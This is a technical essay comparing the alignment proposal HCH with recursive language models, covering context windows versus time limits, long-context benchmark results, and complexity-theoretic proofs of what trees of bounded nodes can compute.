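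| Model | Search, 256K tokens | Search, 1M tokens | Parents, 256K tokens | Parents, 1M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 | 79.4 | 99.96 | 97.5 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 85.7 | 74.3 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 | 68.1 | 99.3 | 83.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 73.7 | 45.4 | 90.1 | 58.5 |

Mythos 5 lost 11.7 points on the search task between the two lengths and only 2.5 on the parents task. At 256,000 tokens it was almost perfect at finding parents, and in four runs out of five its only mistake was to miss a single node in one problem. A model needs only to pick out the links that end in a node's name to find its parents. In a breadth-first search, each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake carries over into the rest of the answer.

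These drops probably overstate context rot over this range, because a longer input also means a larger network to search. Hong and colleagues had already criticised GraphWalks for mixing input length with network size. The comparison between companies is also rough, because the GPT-5.5 scores come from OpenAI, whereas Anthropic changed the scoring of empty answers and clarified the instructions for the search task. Outsiders can't repeat some of the million-token runs through Anthropic's public interface, because those problems exceed its limit of a million tokens.

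Later results are harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, the only long-context test is ProgramBench, in which a model gets a finished program and its documentation, but not the source code, and must write new code that behaves the same way. Fable 5.1 passed 87.6% of the hidden checks, up from 86.3% for Fable 5, in runs that used up to the full million tokens. The model chooses which commands to run and which files to open, much as a programmer would, so this is closer to real work than tracing links between random names. But Anthropic gives one score for runs of all lengths, so a model that worked flawlessly in short runs and poorly in long ones could get the same score as one that was equally good at every length.

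## Where a token limit resembles a time limit and where it does not

The comparison between a model's context window and a human's time limit in HCH depends on four premises:

1. Both limit how much a node can take in.
2. Both limit how long a node can reason, because written reasoning fills the window.
3. Neither limits what the node knew before the question arrived.
4. Neither runs down while the node waits for its subcalls, only when it reads their answers.

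The premises about prior knowledge and waiting hold up best. The premise about reasoning fails once a system erases old text from its context window, as many current systems do.

### Reading

A human with fifteen minutes has to read, think and write in that time. If each page takes two minutes to read, someone who reads five pages has five minutes left to think and write. Reading, thinking and writing share a context window in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, even images and the model's thinking count toward the limit.

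In practice, reading rarely reduces the room for thinking. Claude models with a window of a million tokens can write at most 128,000 tokens per request, so a node that has read 800,000 tokens has as much room to think as one that has read 1,000. Reading reduces that room only above 872,000 tokens. With GPT-5 it never does. OpenAI's *GPT-5* lists a window of 400,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. The remaining 272,000 tokens, which Zhang, Kraska and Khattab give as the window, are the most that GPT-5 accepts as input. A human under the same rules would have separate time limits for reading and thinking, and could not move minutes from one to the other.

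A person can skim a forty-page report in a few minutes, but every page of it uses tokens in a context window, even if little of it matters.

### Reasoning

Many current models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, this takes from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens per response, and new users should leave at least 25,000 tokens free for the reasoning and answer together. In one sample response, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning. A model that reaches the limit while still reasoning returns no visible answer, like a human whose fifteen minutes end before they have written anything. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab saw this in several runs with Qwen3-235B-A22B, another of Alibaba's open models, as an RLM, when its reasoning used up the output limit of a single call.

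Silent thought uses up a human's time just as written thought does, but a model's silent computation takes up no room in its context window. The model does a fixed amount of this computation for each token, and designers could increase that amount. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) gives a theoretical construction in which a model runs its internal state through the same layers L times before it writes a token. Both the window and the number of written tokens can then shrink by a factor of about L. With ten loops, a calculation that needed 20,000 written tokens would need about 2,000. The window is therefore a fair measure of reasoning only for models that do most of their reasoning in writing.

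### Room and time

A more serious objection is that a context window limits space, and it limits time only if nothing is ever erased. In that case every new token takes up space, so a node with room for 100,000 more tokens can take at most 100,000 steps. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) make the same point in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* about ordinary models that only add to their text, where the length of the context determines the total number of reasoning steps.

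A task can fit in a small context window and still take a very long time. A 40-digit binary counter, for example, passes through about 1.1 trillion values. A model that wrote out each value in turn, erasing the previous one, would never need more than a few hundred tokens of window, but at 100 digits a second it would take about 14,000 years to finish.

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, proved a general version of this. They let the oldest token slide out of the window whenever a new one comes in, and they let the model write for as long as it likes. The window then has to grow only with the memory a calculation needs, however long the calculation takes. In their notation,

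WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

Here n is the length of the input and s(n) is an amount of memory, at least n so that the input fits. The left side is the set of problems that a fixed-size model can solve with a window proportional to s(n), and the right side is the set that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve with memory proportional to s(n).

A time limit, by contrast, always limits how much a person can write, too. Someone who writes 40 words a minute can leave at most 600 words of notes after fifteen minutes.

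Commercial systems do erase parts of a model's context. Anthropic recommends compaction as the main way to handle long conversations. In OpenAI's example of a multi-step conversation, the system keeps each step's input and output but discards the reasoning. Anthropic's older Opus and Sonnet models also drop thinking from earlier turns by default, but its recent models keep it. A model that loses its reasoning between turns is like Ought's replacement workers, who have only notes to go on.

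One reply is to count each stretch between compactions as a separate node. A model that compacts ten times is then a chain of eleven nodes that pass on notes, each with a limited number of steps. This seems right for compaction, because the summary marks a clear break. It works less well for a sliding window, where tokens drop out one at a time and no obvious point separates one node from the next.

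### Two extreme nodes

Suppose a node has a window of ten million tokens but may write only one word. Ten million tokens is about 7.5 million words, which would take a person thirteen 40-hour weeks to read. The node might well find a single fact in that text, but it can't write down any intermediate steps. Li and Wang cite earlier proofs that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, can solve only what shallow circuits can if they don't write out their reasoning. A shallow circuit is a network of simple logic gates that may be very wide but is only a few layers deep. It can do a great deal of work in parallel, but it probably can't follow a chain of 10,000 references in which each names the next. A person who read for thirteen weeks would think along the way, whereas this node is closer to thousands of people who each read one page and then have a minute to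 agree on a word.

Suppose a node has a window of 2,000 tokens and may compact as often as it likes. It can see less text at once than a human reads in fifteen minutes, but it can go on working for years. It could run the 40-digit counter to the end. It would fail at any task that requires it to hold more than its window at once, however long it worked. Cui, Wei and He (2026) proved in *Position* that a fixed model that relies on summaries can do no more than a machine with a fixed amount of memory.

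The one-word node has a window 5,000 times larger than the small node's, but the small node is far better at a long chain of dependent steps. A window works as a time limit only for a node that may write until the window is full and can't erase anything. A subcall at the bottom of an RLM comes close to being such a node because it is a single model call that reads its slice, reasons and answers, though it may reach its output limit before it fills its window.

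### What a node already knows

HCH limits how long Hugh may think about a question, but he can still draw on decades of earlier experience. Anthropic similarly distinguishes the context window, which it calls a "working memory", from the data the model learned from. OpenAI says GPT-5's knowledge extends to the end of September 2024, and none of that knowledge takes up room in the window. When GPT-5 searched 1,000 documents for a festival named after a stew, it began with place names it already knew.

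Prior knowledge reduces how much a tree has to work out. After Christiano guessed that a ten-level tree could get from no calculus to general relativity, cousin_it objected that one day is too short to become fluent even in calculus. A model that learned calculus in training avoids this problem but would face it in a field its training data did not cover.

Training can also give a model knowledge that would otherwise take up space in its window. An RLM's root starts each run with a long set of instructions, including several worked examples of how to cut up a text and question a model about the pieces. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab trained Qwen3-8B, which had a window of only 32,000 tokens in their experiments, on 1,000 examples taken from a larger model's runs, so that it already had some of this skill when a run began. The equivalent in HCH would be a Hugh who had practised splitting up questions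 before his time limit began.

### Waiting for subcalls

A human's clock in HCH has to stop during subcalls, but a model needs no such arrangement because, unlike a real person, it does not keep thinking while it waits. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab ran their subcalls one after another, with the root idle until each returned, so hours could pass while the root waited without using any of its token window.

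Reading subcalls' answers, however, can use up the caller's time or tokens. If 1,000 subcalls each return 150 words, a human who reads 240 words a minute would need more than ten hours to read them all. Yang and colleagues study a recursive system simpler than an RLM. It discards a subcall's reasoning but puts the answer directly into the caller's context, where these 1,000 answers would take up about 200,000 tokens. An RLM stores the answers in variables, so its root can count or sort them with a line of code without reading any. Subcalls can therefore use even less of an RLM root's context than they use of a human's time in HCH.

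### How many turns the root gets

The root gets at most K/c turns, the size of its window divided by the number of tokens that each turn adds. With 272,000 tokens of input and 2,000 added per turn,

272,000 / 2,000 = 136 turns

The instructions at the start of the history slightly reduce the number of rounds that fit in the context window. Similarly, a human in HCH who has fifteen minutes can complete fifteen rounds if asking a question and reading the reply takes one minute.

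The two limits differ much more in how many subcalls fit into a round. Ought allows each human up to 100 copies, and someone who used all of them would have nine seconds per copy to write the question and read the answer. A loop in an RLM has no such limit. If each of the 136 turns started 1,000 subcalls, and each subcall read 500,000 characters (the amount that the root's instructions suggest a subcall can handle), they would read about 17 billion tokens in total. Reading alone would cost about $4,250 at the GPT-5-mini price implied by Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's cost estimates, so the budget would limit the number of subcalls before the context window did.

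Systems in which the model must write out every subcall are closer to HCH, because the output limit also caps the number of subcalls. At 100 tokens per subcall, a 128,000-token output has room for 1,280 subcalls.

The limit on turns does not tightly limit the root's total reasoning either. In Algorithm 1, only the code and a short description of its output go into the history. If the root could use its full output allowance on each of 136 turns, it could write about 17 million tokens, or 64 times its input limit.

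Zhang, Kraska and Khattab add that K/c is not a fundamental limit, since a program could move the root's own history into a variable. The root would then look up its past decisions with code, just as it looks up parts of the prompt, and could continue for any number of turns.

### The prompt variable as a pointer

The variable that holds an RLM's prompt works much like one of Ought's pointers, since the root can pass on text it has not read. Christiano's guess about general relativity was about a version of HCH "strengthened" by pointers, which resembles an RLM more closely than his basic definition, which has none.

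Code in an RLM can do more with a variable than a human in Ought's scheme can do with a pointer. To find a name in a book, people in Ought's scheme have to open page after page until somebody sees it. The root of an RLM can search millions of tokens for the name with one command, and nodes read only the matching lines. The root can also split the text at any character, whereas a pointer leads only to pieces that someone has already marked out.

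In another respect, the simplest RLMs can do less than Ought's humans. At recursion depth 1, a subcall has to take in its whole slice of text, whereas one of Ought's humans can look at the first page and pass on the rest. A subcall can do this only at recursion depth 2 or more.

Ought also wants data that nobody can change once it exists. If one human could alter a document that others were using, it would be less clear what each of them was supposed to do. The variables in a REPL can change at any time, but this matters less because subcalls can't access the root's variables. A simple subcall has no REPL session, and a full RLM has its own.

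Pointers and subcalls solve different problems. As Yang and colleagues note, recursion does not shorten the text that a call has to read. If the answer is in a long input, subcalls help only once some other mechanism has made the right part accessible. An RLM's success on a very long text may be due mostly to the variable and the search command, and only slightly to the tree of subcalls.

### What the REPL adds

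The REPL is the largest difference between an RLM and plain HCH. It stores millions of tokens exactly, while humans who pass on notes lose details at every step. It also computes without using any node. A computer can sort a million numbers in about a second, while Ought's humans would need more than 330,000 hours.

Cui and colleagues point out that if the program around a model can run Python, the whole system can in principle carry out any computation, whatever the model is like. In the limiting case, the nodes contribute nothing. A correct answer from an RLM therefore doesn't by itself show that many bounded nodes produced it together.

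Defenders of the comparison can reply that HCH never ruled out computers. Ought lists programming notebooks and virtual machines among the possible workspaces, and one of its three ways to handle waiting has the human write a program that combines the answers. A Hugh with Python could sort a million numbers as fast as GPT-5 can. This makes the REPL compatible with HCH, but doesn't settle how much of the work the humans or the model calls do.

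Experiments can separate the effect of the REPL from the effect of additional nodes. An RLM at recursion depth 0 has only its REPL, so any advantage at depth 1 must come from the additional nodes. In Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's experiments, Qwen3-Coder fell back on keyword rules when it had to sort questions into categories without subcalls, because ordinary code can't tell what a sentence is about. With subcalls, other model calls categorized the questions line by line.

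### Context rot and the clock

Nothing in HCH corresponds to context rot, since a person's fourteenth minute is usually about as good as their first.

One could use effective context as the limit. The instructions for RLMs already do something similar by suggesting how many characters to send to each subcall. Effective context depends on the task, while fifteen minutes is the same length for every question. This difference is smaller than it may seem, because how far a person gets in fifteen minutes also depends on the question.

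A harder problem is that context rot gives no signal. When time runs out, Hugh knows that he hasn't finished. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could then report no progress, and the Hugh above him could split the question differently. A model that misses a line halfway through a long text may instead return a confident wrong answer, so the node above has no reason to try again. GPT models often gave such answers in Chroma's tests.

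### Who sets the limit

The designers of an HCH tree choose its time limit, but users can't choose the size of a model's context window. They can set other limits that are closer to a time limit. OpenAI lets users cap the number of tokens in a response and choose how much effort the model puts into reasoning. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a token budget for a whole task, which covers thinking, tool calls, their results and output. The model sees a running countdown and tries to finish within the budget, although the budget is advisory. Of Anthropic's models, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are also shown how much of their context window is left.

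Researchers who build RLMs also set their own limits. In one training experiment, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab allowed 20 turns of at most 4,096 output tokens each, far fewer turns than the context window would have permitted.

The origin of a limit does not affect what a node can compute, so this objection barely weakens the comparison on capability. It matters more for safety, since one purpose of short time limits was to keep each assistant weak enough to trust. Nobody chose a million-token window for that reason, and a node that can read several books before it answers may not be weak enough.

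### Different models in one tree

Every human in HCH is Hugh, but a GPT-5 root sends its subcalls to GPT-5-mini, which makes the tree weaker than one built entirely from GPT-5. If this tree still beats GPT-5 working alone, the result is, if anything, more impressive. If it fails, the smaller model may be the cause, so the failure is only weak evidence about HCH.

Qwen3-Coder is closer to HCH because it handled its own subcalls. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that it often made syntax errors in its code, and that with deeper recursion the subcalls made them too. This is a drawback of using the same node everywhere, and copies of Hugh would likewise share his blind spots.

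### A clock or a workspace

In most respects, a context window is more like Ought's visible workspace than like the clock. Both count symbols. Both also make the node's policy finite. Cui and colleagues describe a model with a window of N tokens as a fixed function

T: Σᴺ → Δ(Σ)

where Σ is the vocabulary, Σᴺ is the set of all texts of N tokens, and Δ(Σ) is the set of probability distributions over the next token. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and N = 272,000, the number of possible inputs has about 1.36 million digits, but it is finite. And a node with a small workspace or a small window can keep going for a very long time if it may erase what it has written.

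A context window is an imperfect match for Ought's workspace because the workspace holds questions, answers and notes, but not the human's thoughts. A model that reasons in writing uses up its window as it thinks. If nothing is erased during a single call, the window limits both what the model can see and how long it can think. A cap on output tokens is a closer equivalent to the time limit alone.

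The difference between a token limit and a time limit affects which experiments bear on which part of HCH. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab mostly tested RLMs on long inputs, which are difficult because no node can see everything or use all of it well. Those tests are mainly about small workspaces. They also tested RLMs on LongCoT-mini, which is difficult because it has a long series of subproblems that depend on one another. It is a closer test of what Hugh could do with only fifteen minutes.

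## What a tree of bounded nodes can compute in principle

The results of experiments on particular models depend both on what a tree of limited nodes can do and on how well today's nodes do their part. Proofs can isolate the first by assuming that no node ever makes a mistake. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), Evan Hubinger worked out which problems HCH could solve under that assumption, with and without pointers. Yang and colleagues later did much the same for language models that call themselves. In both cases, a deep enough tree can solve problems far beyond any single node, though often only with an impractically large number of calls.

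### Four classes of problem

Complexity theory groups yes-or-no problems by how much time or memory a computer needs as the input gets longer. If n is the length of the input, then:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.
- PSPACE contains the problems for which the computer's memory grows no faster than a fixed power of n, however long the work takes.
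- EXP contains the problems that a computer can solve in 2ⁿ steps, or in 2 to some fixed power of n.
- The decidable problems, written R, are all those that some program always answers correctly in the end, with no limit on time or memory.

Each class includes the ones before it. P is smaller than EXP, and researchers widely believe that PSPACE is smaller than EXP too.

Hubinger assumes a human who can solve every problem in P and nothing harder. This human's time limit grows with the question, so if the limit is n², a question twice as long gets four times as much time. The limit can't be a fixed fifteen minutes, because then there would be a longest question that anyone could read, and complexity classes only describe what happens as inputs keep getting longer.

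He also assumes training has worked perfectly, so that the model answers every question exactly as the human would with the model's help. A scheme then "accesses" a class if, for each problem in the class, the human has some strategy that makes all the model's answers correct. The definition doesn't require that anyone be able to check those answers, and it doesn't count the computing power the model needs.

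### Passing on the whole tape

The proofs use Turing machines. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each cell, and a head that sits on one cell. It also has a state, which is one of a short list of labels. At each step, the state and the symbol under the head determine what the machine writes there, which way the head moves and which state comes next, according to a fixed table of rules. Turing machines can compute anything an ordinary program can.

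In Hubinger's first proof, each node receives the problem, the current state and the entire tape. It carries out one step and hands the new tape to a single new node. When a node reaches an accepting or rejecting state, the nodes above it pass its answer back to the root. The nodes form a chain, like Ought's row of workers, and the notes they pass on must contain the machine's entire memory. A human can copy the tape only if its length is at most polynomial in n, so this strategy reaches PSPACE.

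### Asking about one cell at a time

That turned out to be an underestimate. A commenter sketched a proof that HCH without pointers reaches EXP, and Hubinger replied that he already had a version of his own, which he published on 22 July 2020. In his version nobody passes on the tape. Nodes ask each other only two kinds of question:

- The state question: after step i, what state is the machine in, and what symbol is under its head?
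- The cell question: after step i, what symbol is in the cell j places to the right of the head? (A negative j means left.)

Answers for step i follow from answers for step i − 1. To answer a state question, a node asks for the previous state and symbol and the symbols on either side of the head. It then looks up the rule and works out where the head lands. To answer a cell question, a node asks for the previous state and symbol, looks up the head's move h (−1, 0 or 1), and asks about the cell j + h places from the head's old position. For step 0, the node reads the answer from the problem.

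Take a machine that adds one to a binary number. It starts on the last digit, in a state called "carry". If it reads a 1 in that state, it writes 0, moves left and stays in "carry". If it reads a 0, it writes 1, stays where it is and enters the state "done". Starting from 011, which is three, it runs like this:

| After step | Tape | Head on | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 011 | Last digit | Carry |
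| 1 | 010 | Middle digit | Carry |
| 2 | 000 | First digit | Carry |
| 3 | 100 | First digit | Done |

No node in the tree ever sees this table. Suppose the root wants the state after step 3.

**Step 1.** The node with the state question for step 1 asks three questions about step 0. It learns that the state was "carry" over a 1, that the left neighbour was 1 and that the right neighbour was blank. The head therefore moved left onto a 1, so the node answers "carry, 1". This takes four invocations, including the node itself.

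**Step 2.** The node asks the state question for step 1, which again takes four invocations. It also asks for the left and right neighbours after step 1. The left neighbour takes three invocations, because the node that gets this question finds out that the head had just moved left, and then needs the cell two places left of the starting position, which holds 0. The right neighbour takes only two, because it is the cell the head just moved off. The node with that question already knows which rule applied, and that rule wrote a 0. The head moved left again, onto the 0, so the answer is "carry, 0", after 1 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 10 invocations.

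**Step 3.** The question about the previous state takes 10 invocations, the one about the left neighbour takes 8, and the one about the right neighbour takes 5. The rule for "carry" over a 0 is to write 1 and end the run, so the answer is "done, 1", after 24 invocations.

As Hubinger words the rule, a node asked about the cell that was just under the head returns the symbol that was there before the machine overwrote it, which would give wrong answers as soon as the head came back. This is easy to fix, since the node can look up what the machine wrote and return that instead. Hubinger also starts the machine on a blank tape, whereas here the nodes at step 0 read the input.

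If the head never moves, no neighbour gets this shortcut, and the counts rise to 4, 11 and 28. These are the most that any machine can need. With a(i) for the state question and b(i) for a cell question,

a(i) = 1 + a(i − 1) + 2b(i − 1)

b(i) = 1 + a(i − 1) + b(i − 1)

and a(0) = b(0) = 1. Each further step multiplies the count by about 2.4. Ten steps take up to 13,859 invocations, and a hundred take up to about 4 × 10³⁸.

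Most of that is repetition. The 24 invocations for step 3 cover only 13 different questions. If the nodes shared a cache of every question already answered, a hundred steps would take at most about 20,000 invocations. Plain HCH has no cache, which is why Vaniver's Hughs might prove the same lemma thousands of times.

Each node does little work. It reads the problem, a step number and an offset, and gets two or three short answers. Step numbers are short even when the run is long. A trillion has 13 digits, and 2¹⁰⁰ has 31. A machine that solves a problem in EXP may run for 2^(n^k) steps on an input of length n, for some constant k, but each step number has only on the order of n^k digits. A human in HCH has time to read that many, even though the tape could be far too long for anyone to copy.

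### Why pointers reach further

If a machine runs for much longer than that, even the step number becomes too long for a node to read. Pointers remove the need for a step number. Hubinger goes back to the chain from his first proof, but now gives each node the state, the symbol under the head, and two pointers, one to everything left of the head and one to everything right of it.

Suppose the rule is to write a 0 and move right. The node makes a new left-hand list, consisting of the 0 followed by the pointer to the old list. It opens the right-hand pointer just far enough to see one cell, and passes the result on. This takes the same time for a tape of ten cells as for a tape of ten trillion. Copying the problem into the next question takes time proportional to n, and no other part of the node's work grows. The chain can therefore run any machine that eventually stops, so HCH with pointers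 can solve every decidable problem.

Hubinger's result with pointers is close to the observation that a small processor with unlimited memory can run any program. Each node makes only one subcall, so the extra computational power comes from the storage the pointers refer to, not from branching.

### Local and global space

Yang and colleagues presented their results at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. In their model, a context that makes a subcall goes onto a stack and waits there while the new context works. The subcall may make subcalls of its own, so the stack can grow tall, but the model only ever attends to the context on top. They measure a stack S of contexts s in two ways:

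global space = Σ |s|

local space = max |s|

Here |s| is the length of a context in tokens. If a thousand contexts of 2,000 tokens each are waiting, the global space is two million tokens and the local space is 2,000. Only the local space has to fit in the context window, because the program can keep the waiting contexts on disk.

In the theorems, S(n) is the limit on local space for an input of length n, and O(S) means "at most some constant times S". The simplest case is a single context that never makes a subcall or erases anything. Theorem 2 puts its power between two bounds:

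TIME(O(S)) ⊆ single context ⊆ TIME(Õ(S²))

TIME(x) is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in x steps, and the tilde means ignoring logarithmic factors. A context of S tokens holds at most S steps of written reasoning. A Turing machine may need about S² steps to simulate the model's reasoning, because the model can look back over the whole context each time it writes a token.

Theorem 1 covers recursion to any depth:

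TIME(2^O(S)) ⊆ recursive models with local space O(S)

A tree whose nodes each hold S tokens can do a calculation whose length is exponential in S. The main proof closely resembles Hubinger's, but it numbers the cells of the Turing machine's tape from a fixed starting point, so it needs an extra kind of question about where the head is. Each context holds the input and a few numbers of about log₂ T bits, where T is the number of steps. For a trillion steps, each of these numbers has about 40 bits.

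Only local space stays small. The stack can grow as deep as the number of steps in the calculation, so a trillion steps may leave a trillion contexts waiting. Yang and colleagues calculate that, without a cache, the number of calls for a calculation of T steps can grow like 4ᵀ, which is about 10⁶⁰² for a thousand steps. With a cache, the total would grow no faster than a fixed power of T, but their basic model doesn't include one.

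### Shallow recursion and compaction

By Theorem 3, recursion to a fixed depth, such as two or three levels, reaches SPACE(S), the class of problems that a Turing machine can solve with memory proportional to S.

The construction needs only two levels. A worker at the lower level simulates the machine step by step until its context is nearly full, then returns a summary of the tape and a request for a new worker. The context above only passes that request on. If a worker starts with a summary of N tokens, adds up to 2N more and then writes a new summary of N tokens, no context needs much more than 4N tokens. This is the same method as compaction and Ought's chain of workers with notes.

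In Yang and colleagues' framework, recursion with a fixed number of levels can do no more than a single context with compaction. If only three contexts exist at any time and each has at most L symbols, an ordinary computer can imitate the whole system with memory for about 3L symbols. The same argument covers every method that keeps to one context, however cleverly it summarises or deletes, so compaction is the best possible method for a single context.

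Deep recursion also has a provable limit. Nodes that hold at most L symbols can ask only about 2^O(L) different questions. A computer could list them all in a table and fill in the answers in rounds, each time working out those that depend only on answers it already has. When a round adds nothing new, the table is complete. With two symbols and questions of up to 20 symbols, the table has about two million entries. This procedure can solve, in exponential time, any problem that an arrangement of such nodes can solve, however elaborate the program around them.

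If the room in each node is a fixed power of n, the results line up with Hubinger's:

| Arrangement | What it can solve |
|---|---|
| One context, nothing erased | P |
| Compaction, or recursion to a fixed depth | PSPACE |
| Recursion to any depth | EXP |
| Recursion to any depth, with pointers | Every decidable problem |

Hubinger limits each node's time, while Yang and colleagues limit its space. With recursion to any depth and no pointers, both kinds of tree reach EXP, but the difference matters a great deal in a shallow tree. If HCH has only three levels and each human's time is polynomial in n, each human can make only polynomially many subcalls, so the whole tree does polynomial work and stays within P. The two-level construction reaches PSPACE because the upper context can delegate work exponentially many times, clearing each request from the context after sending it. A human limited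 to polynomial time could not make that many requests. A context window is therefore a good stand-in for a time limit in very deep trees but a poor one in shallow trees.

Actual RLMs have gone no deeper than three levels. Yang and colleagues count Zhang, Kraska and Khattab's method among the shallow ones that can do no more than compaction. This seems hasty, because their ceiling counts all the text stored by the program around a node, and an RLM's REPL may store millions of tokens that no node ever reads. The theorem still applies if L is the size of the REPL's memory, but L is then no longer a limit on what the model can attend to.

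### Inputs that do not fit

All three theorems require S(n) ≥ n, so each node must have room for the whole input. Hubinger's proof without pointers also requires this, because every question begins with a copy of the problem. The document collection with the beauty pageant was about thirty times too long for GPT-5's context window, so the theorems don't apply there. Recursion reduces only the working memory, the part of a context that isn't input, which is why Yang and colleagues single out needle-in-a-haystack tests as a case where subcalls alone don't help.

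In the worked example, only the nodes at step 0 read the input, and each needs a single symbol from a known position. If they could look up "character 4,000,017 of the prompt" through a pointer, no node would have to hold the rest, and the simulation could run in contexts of perhaps a few hundred tokens. The prompt variable in an RLM allows this kind of lookup. An RLM with enough levels could therefore, in principle, do for inputs longer than its window what the theorems prove possible for short inputs, though it would need the variable as well as the subcalls.

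### Training small models to recurse

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models can learn to work this way. Their first task was satisfiability, or SAT: given a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, decide whether some combination of values meets them all. They wrote the conditions as puzzles about people. In one, scientists decide whether to join a project, and four of the conditions are:

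1. Alice joins or Carol doesn't.
2. Alice doesn't join or Carol does.
3. Alice joins or Carol joins.
4. Alice doesn't join or Carol doesn't.

The root makes a subcall that supposes Alice joins. That node supposes that Carol joins too, and its own subcall finds that this breaks condition 4. If Carol stays out, condition 2 fails, so the node answers that Alice can't join. The root then supposes that Alice stays out. In that case, condition 1 keeps Carol out but condition 3 requires Carol to join, so the puzzle has no solution. Each node sees the whole puzzle and the choices made so far, but none of the reasoning in other branches.

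Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, was trained on worked examples of this procedure. The examples had at most 30 conditions, while the hard test puzzles had 31 to 50.

| Accuracy (%) | Recursive 3B model | Qwen3-235B | GPT-4o | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 98 | 88.0 | 69.9 | 50 |
| Medium | 95 | 64.8 | 55.2 | 50 |
| Hard | 64 | 51.4 | 48.8 | 50 |

The comparison overstates the benefit of recursion because the 3B model was trained on this exact kind of puzzle, while the larger models were only prompted. Some of its lead must come from that training, and the SAT test doesn't include the same model trained to write out the search in one context for comparison. With 100 puzzles per level, the true score on hard ones could plausibly be from 54% to 73%, which is better than guessing but not by much.

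The second experiment is a fairer test. The task was to decide whether the player to move can force a win in Go on a 4×4 board. Three copies of a tiny model, each with about 3.2 million parameters, learned from the same proofs in different formats. The first wrote each proof as a single transcript. The second used PENCIL, a form of compaction that replaces each finished part of the proof with its result. The third made a subcall for each new position and got back only "win" or "lose".

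On positions like those in training, the recursive model reproduced 91.8% of the proofs exactly, against 73.4% for the single-transcript model and 71.0% for PENCIL. When the models were trained on positions with shorter proofs and tested on positions with longer ones, the recursive model reproduced 38.5%, the single-transcript model 1.0% and PENCIL 5.6%. Written as single transcripts, the proofs averaged 677 tokens in training and 6,956 in the test.

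For these scores, the model predicted each token from the correct proof up to that point, so an early mistake could not cause later ones, but it still had to get every token right. If mistakes were independent and every proof were of average length, 38.5% would mean about one mistake in 10,000 tokens for the recursive model, and 1.0% would mean about one in 1,500 for the single transcript.

Yang and colleagues also had the models write whole proofs on their own, though only for positions of the usual length. Counting an answer only if its proof was valid, the recursive model scored 96.9%, PENCIL 90.6% and the single transcript 81.6%. All three scored above 96% on the final answer alone, so a model can often name the winner without a sound proof.

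These results are good evidence that short, separate contexts make a long search easier to learn. They don't test the theorems, because SAT is in PSPACE, so compaction could solve it in principle, and a 4×4 board has only finitely many positions. PENCIL never needed more than 595 tokens at once on ordinary positions, and the recursive model never needed more than 54. PENCIL had enough room, so it probably did worse because its format was harder to learn.

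### What the proofs leave out

Rohin Shah, who reviewed Hubinger's post for the *Alignment Newsletter*, doubted that the theorems apply directly to reality. Trained models will make errors, which can spread, and people can't solve every problem in P. Shah can't multiply a trillion numbers together, for example, although that is in P. Yet he can solve any SAT problem with fewer than ten conditions, even though SAT in general is thought to lie outside P. He wrote that "Complexity classes impose scaling limits; humans have resource limits", and a fifteen-minute limit on deliberation is of the second kind.

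He still thought the exercise worthwhile, and compared it to proving that a learning algorithm would find the best policy given unlimited data and computing power. Nobody has unlimited data, but he would trust an algorithm more if it had such a proof.

The number of calls is harder to justify. Even with a perfect cache, a calculation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps needs at least 10³⁰ calls, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion calls a second. Hubinger's definitions don't count these calls, because they assume the trained model already gives the answer that the whole tree would reach. Another commenter argued that if no physical machine can solve problems outside P in practice, nobody can build the perfect model that arguments for HCH's safety usually assume. Hubinger agreed with the main point, but he thought it meant that researchers need guarantees that also hold for imperfect models, not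 that the schemes are bad.

Shah also had doubts about simulating Turing machines, because he does not expect anyone to use these schemes that way. He preferred the earlier proof for debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Debate reaches PSPACE because narrowing down a disagreement is like looking for a winning line in a two-player game, and he expects real debates to work much the same way.

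Yang and colleagues have a second proof of Theorem 1 that partly answers this objection, because its nodes ask questions that a person might actually ask. Each node gets a position in something like a game and asks two new nodes about the two positions that can follow. At some positions one favourable answer is enough, and at others both must be favourable. People break up hard questions in this way too. A mathematician whose proof depends on lemmas A, B and C needs all three, while someone looking for any proof at all needs only one approach to work.

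Neither version helps find the method. Another of Hubinger's commenters pointed out that a program that ignores its input and prints a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs in constant time, so printing that proof is trivially in P. It took mathematicians more than 350 years to be able to write that program. In Hubinger's proof, the human already knows the rules of a machine that solves the problem, and the tree only carries them out. An ordinary computer could apply the same rules far more easily. People mostly hope that HCH will help with the earlier step of finding a procedure when nobody has one yet.

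## What the long-context benchmarks show about subcalls

An RLM's high score is evidence about HCH only to the extent that it comes from subcalls rather than from the REPL and the prompt stored in it.

### GPT-5 with and without subcalls

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab separated these two sources by running GPT-5 at recursion depth 0, without subcalls, and then at depths 1, 2 and 3.

| Test | GPT-5 alone | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
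|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |

The average score across the four tests is 17 for GPT-5 alone, 56 at depth 0 and 71 at depth 3. By that rough measure, about three quarters of the gain comes from code and a stored prompt, and the rest from subcalls, though the proportions vary widely between tests.

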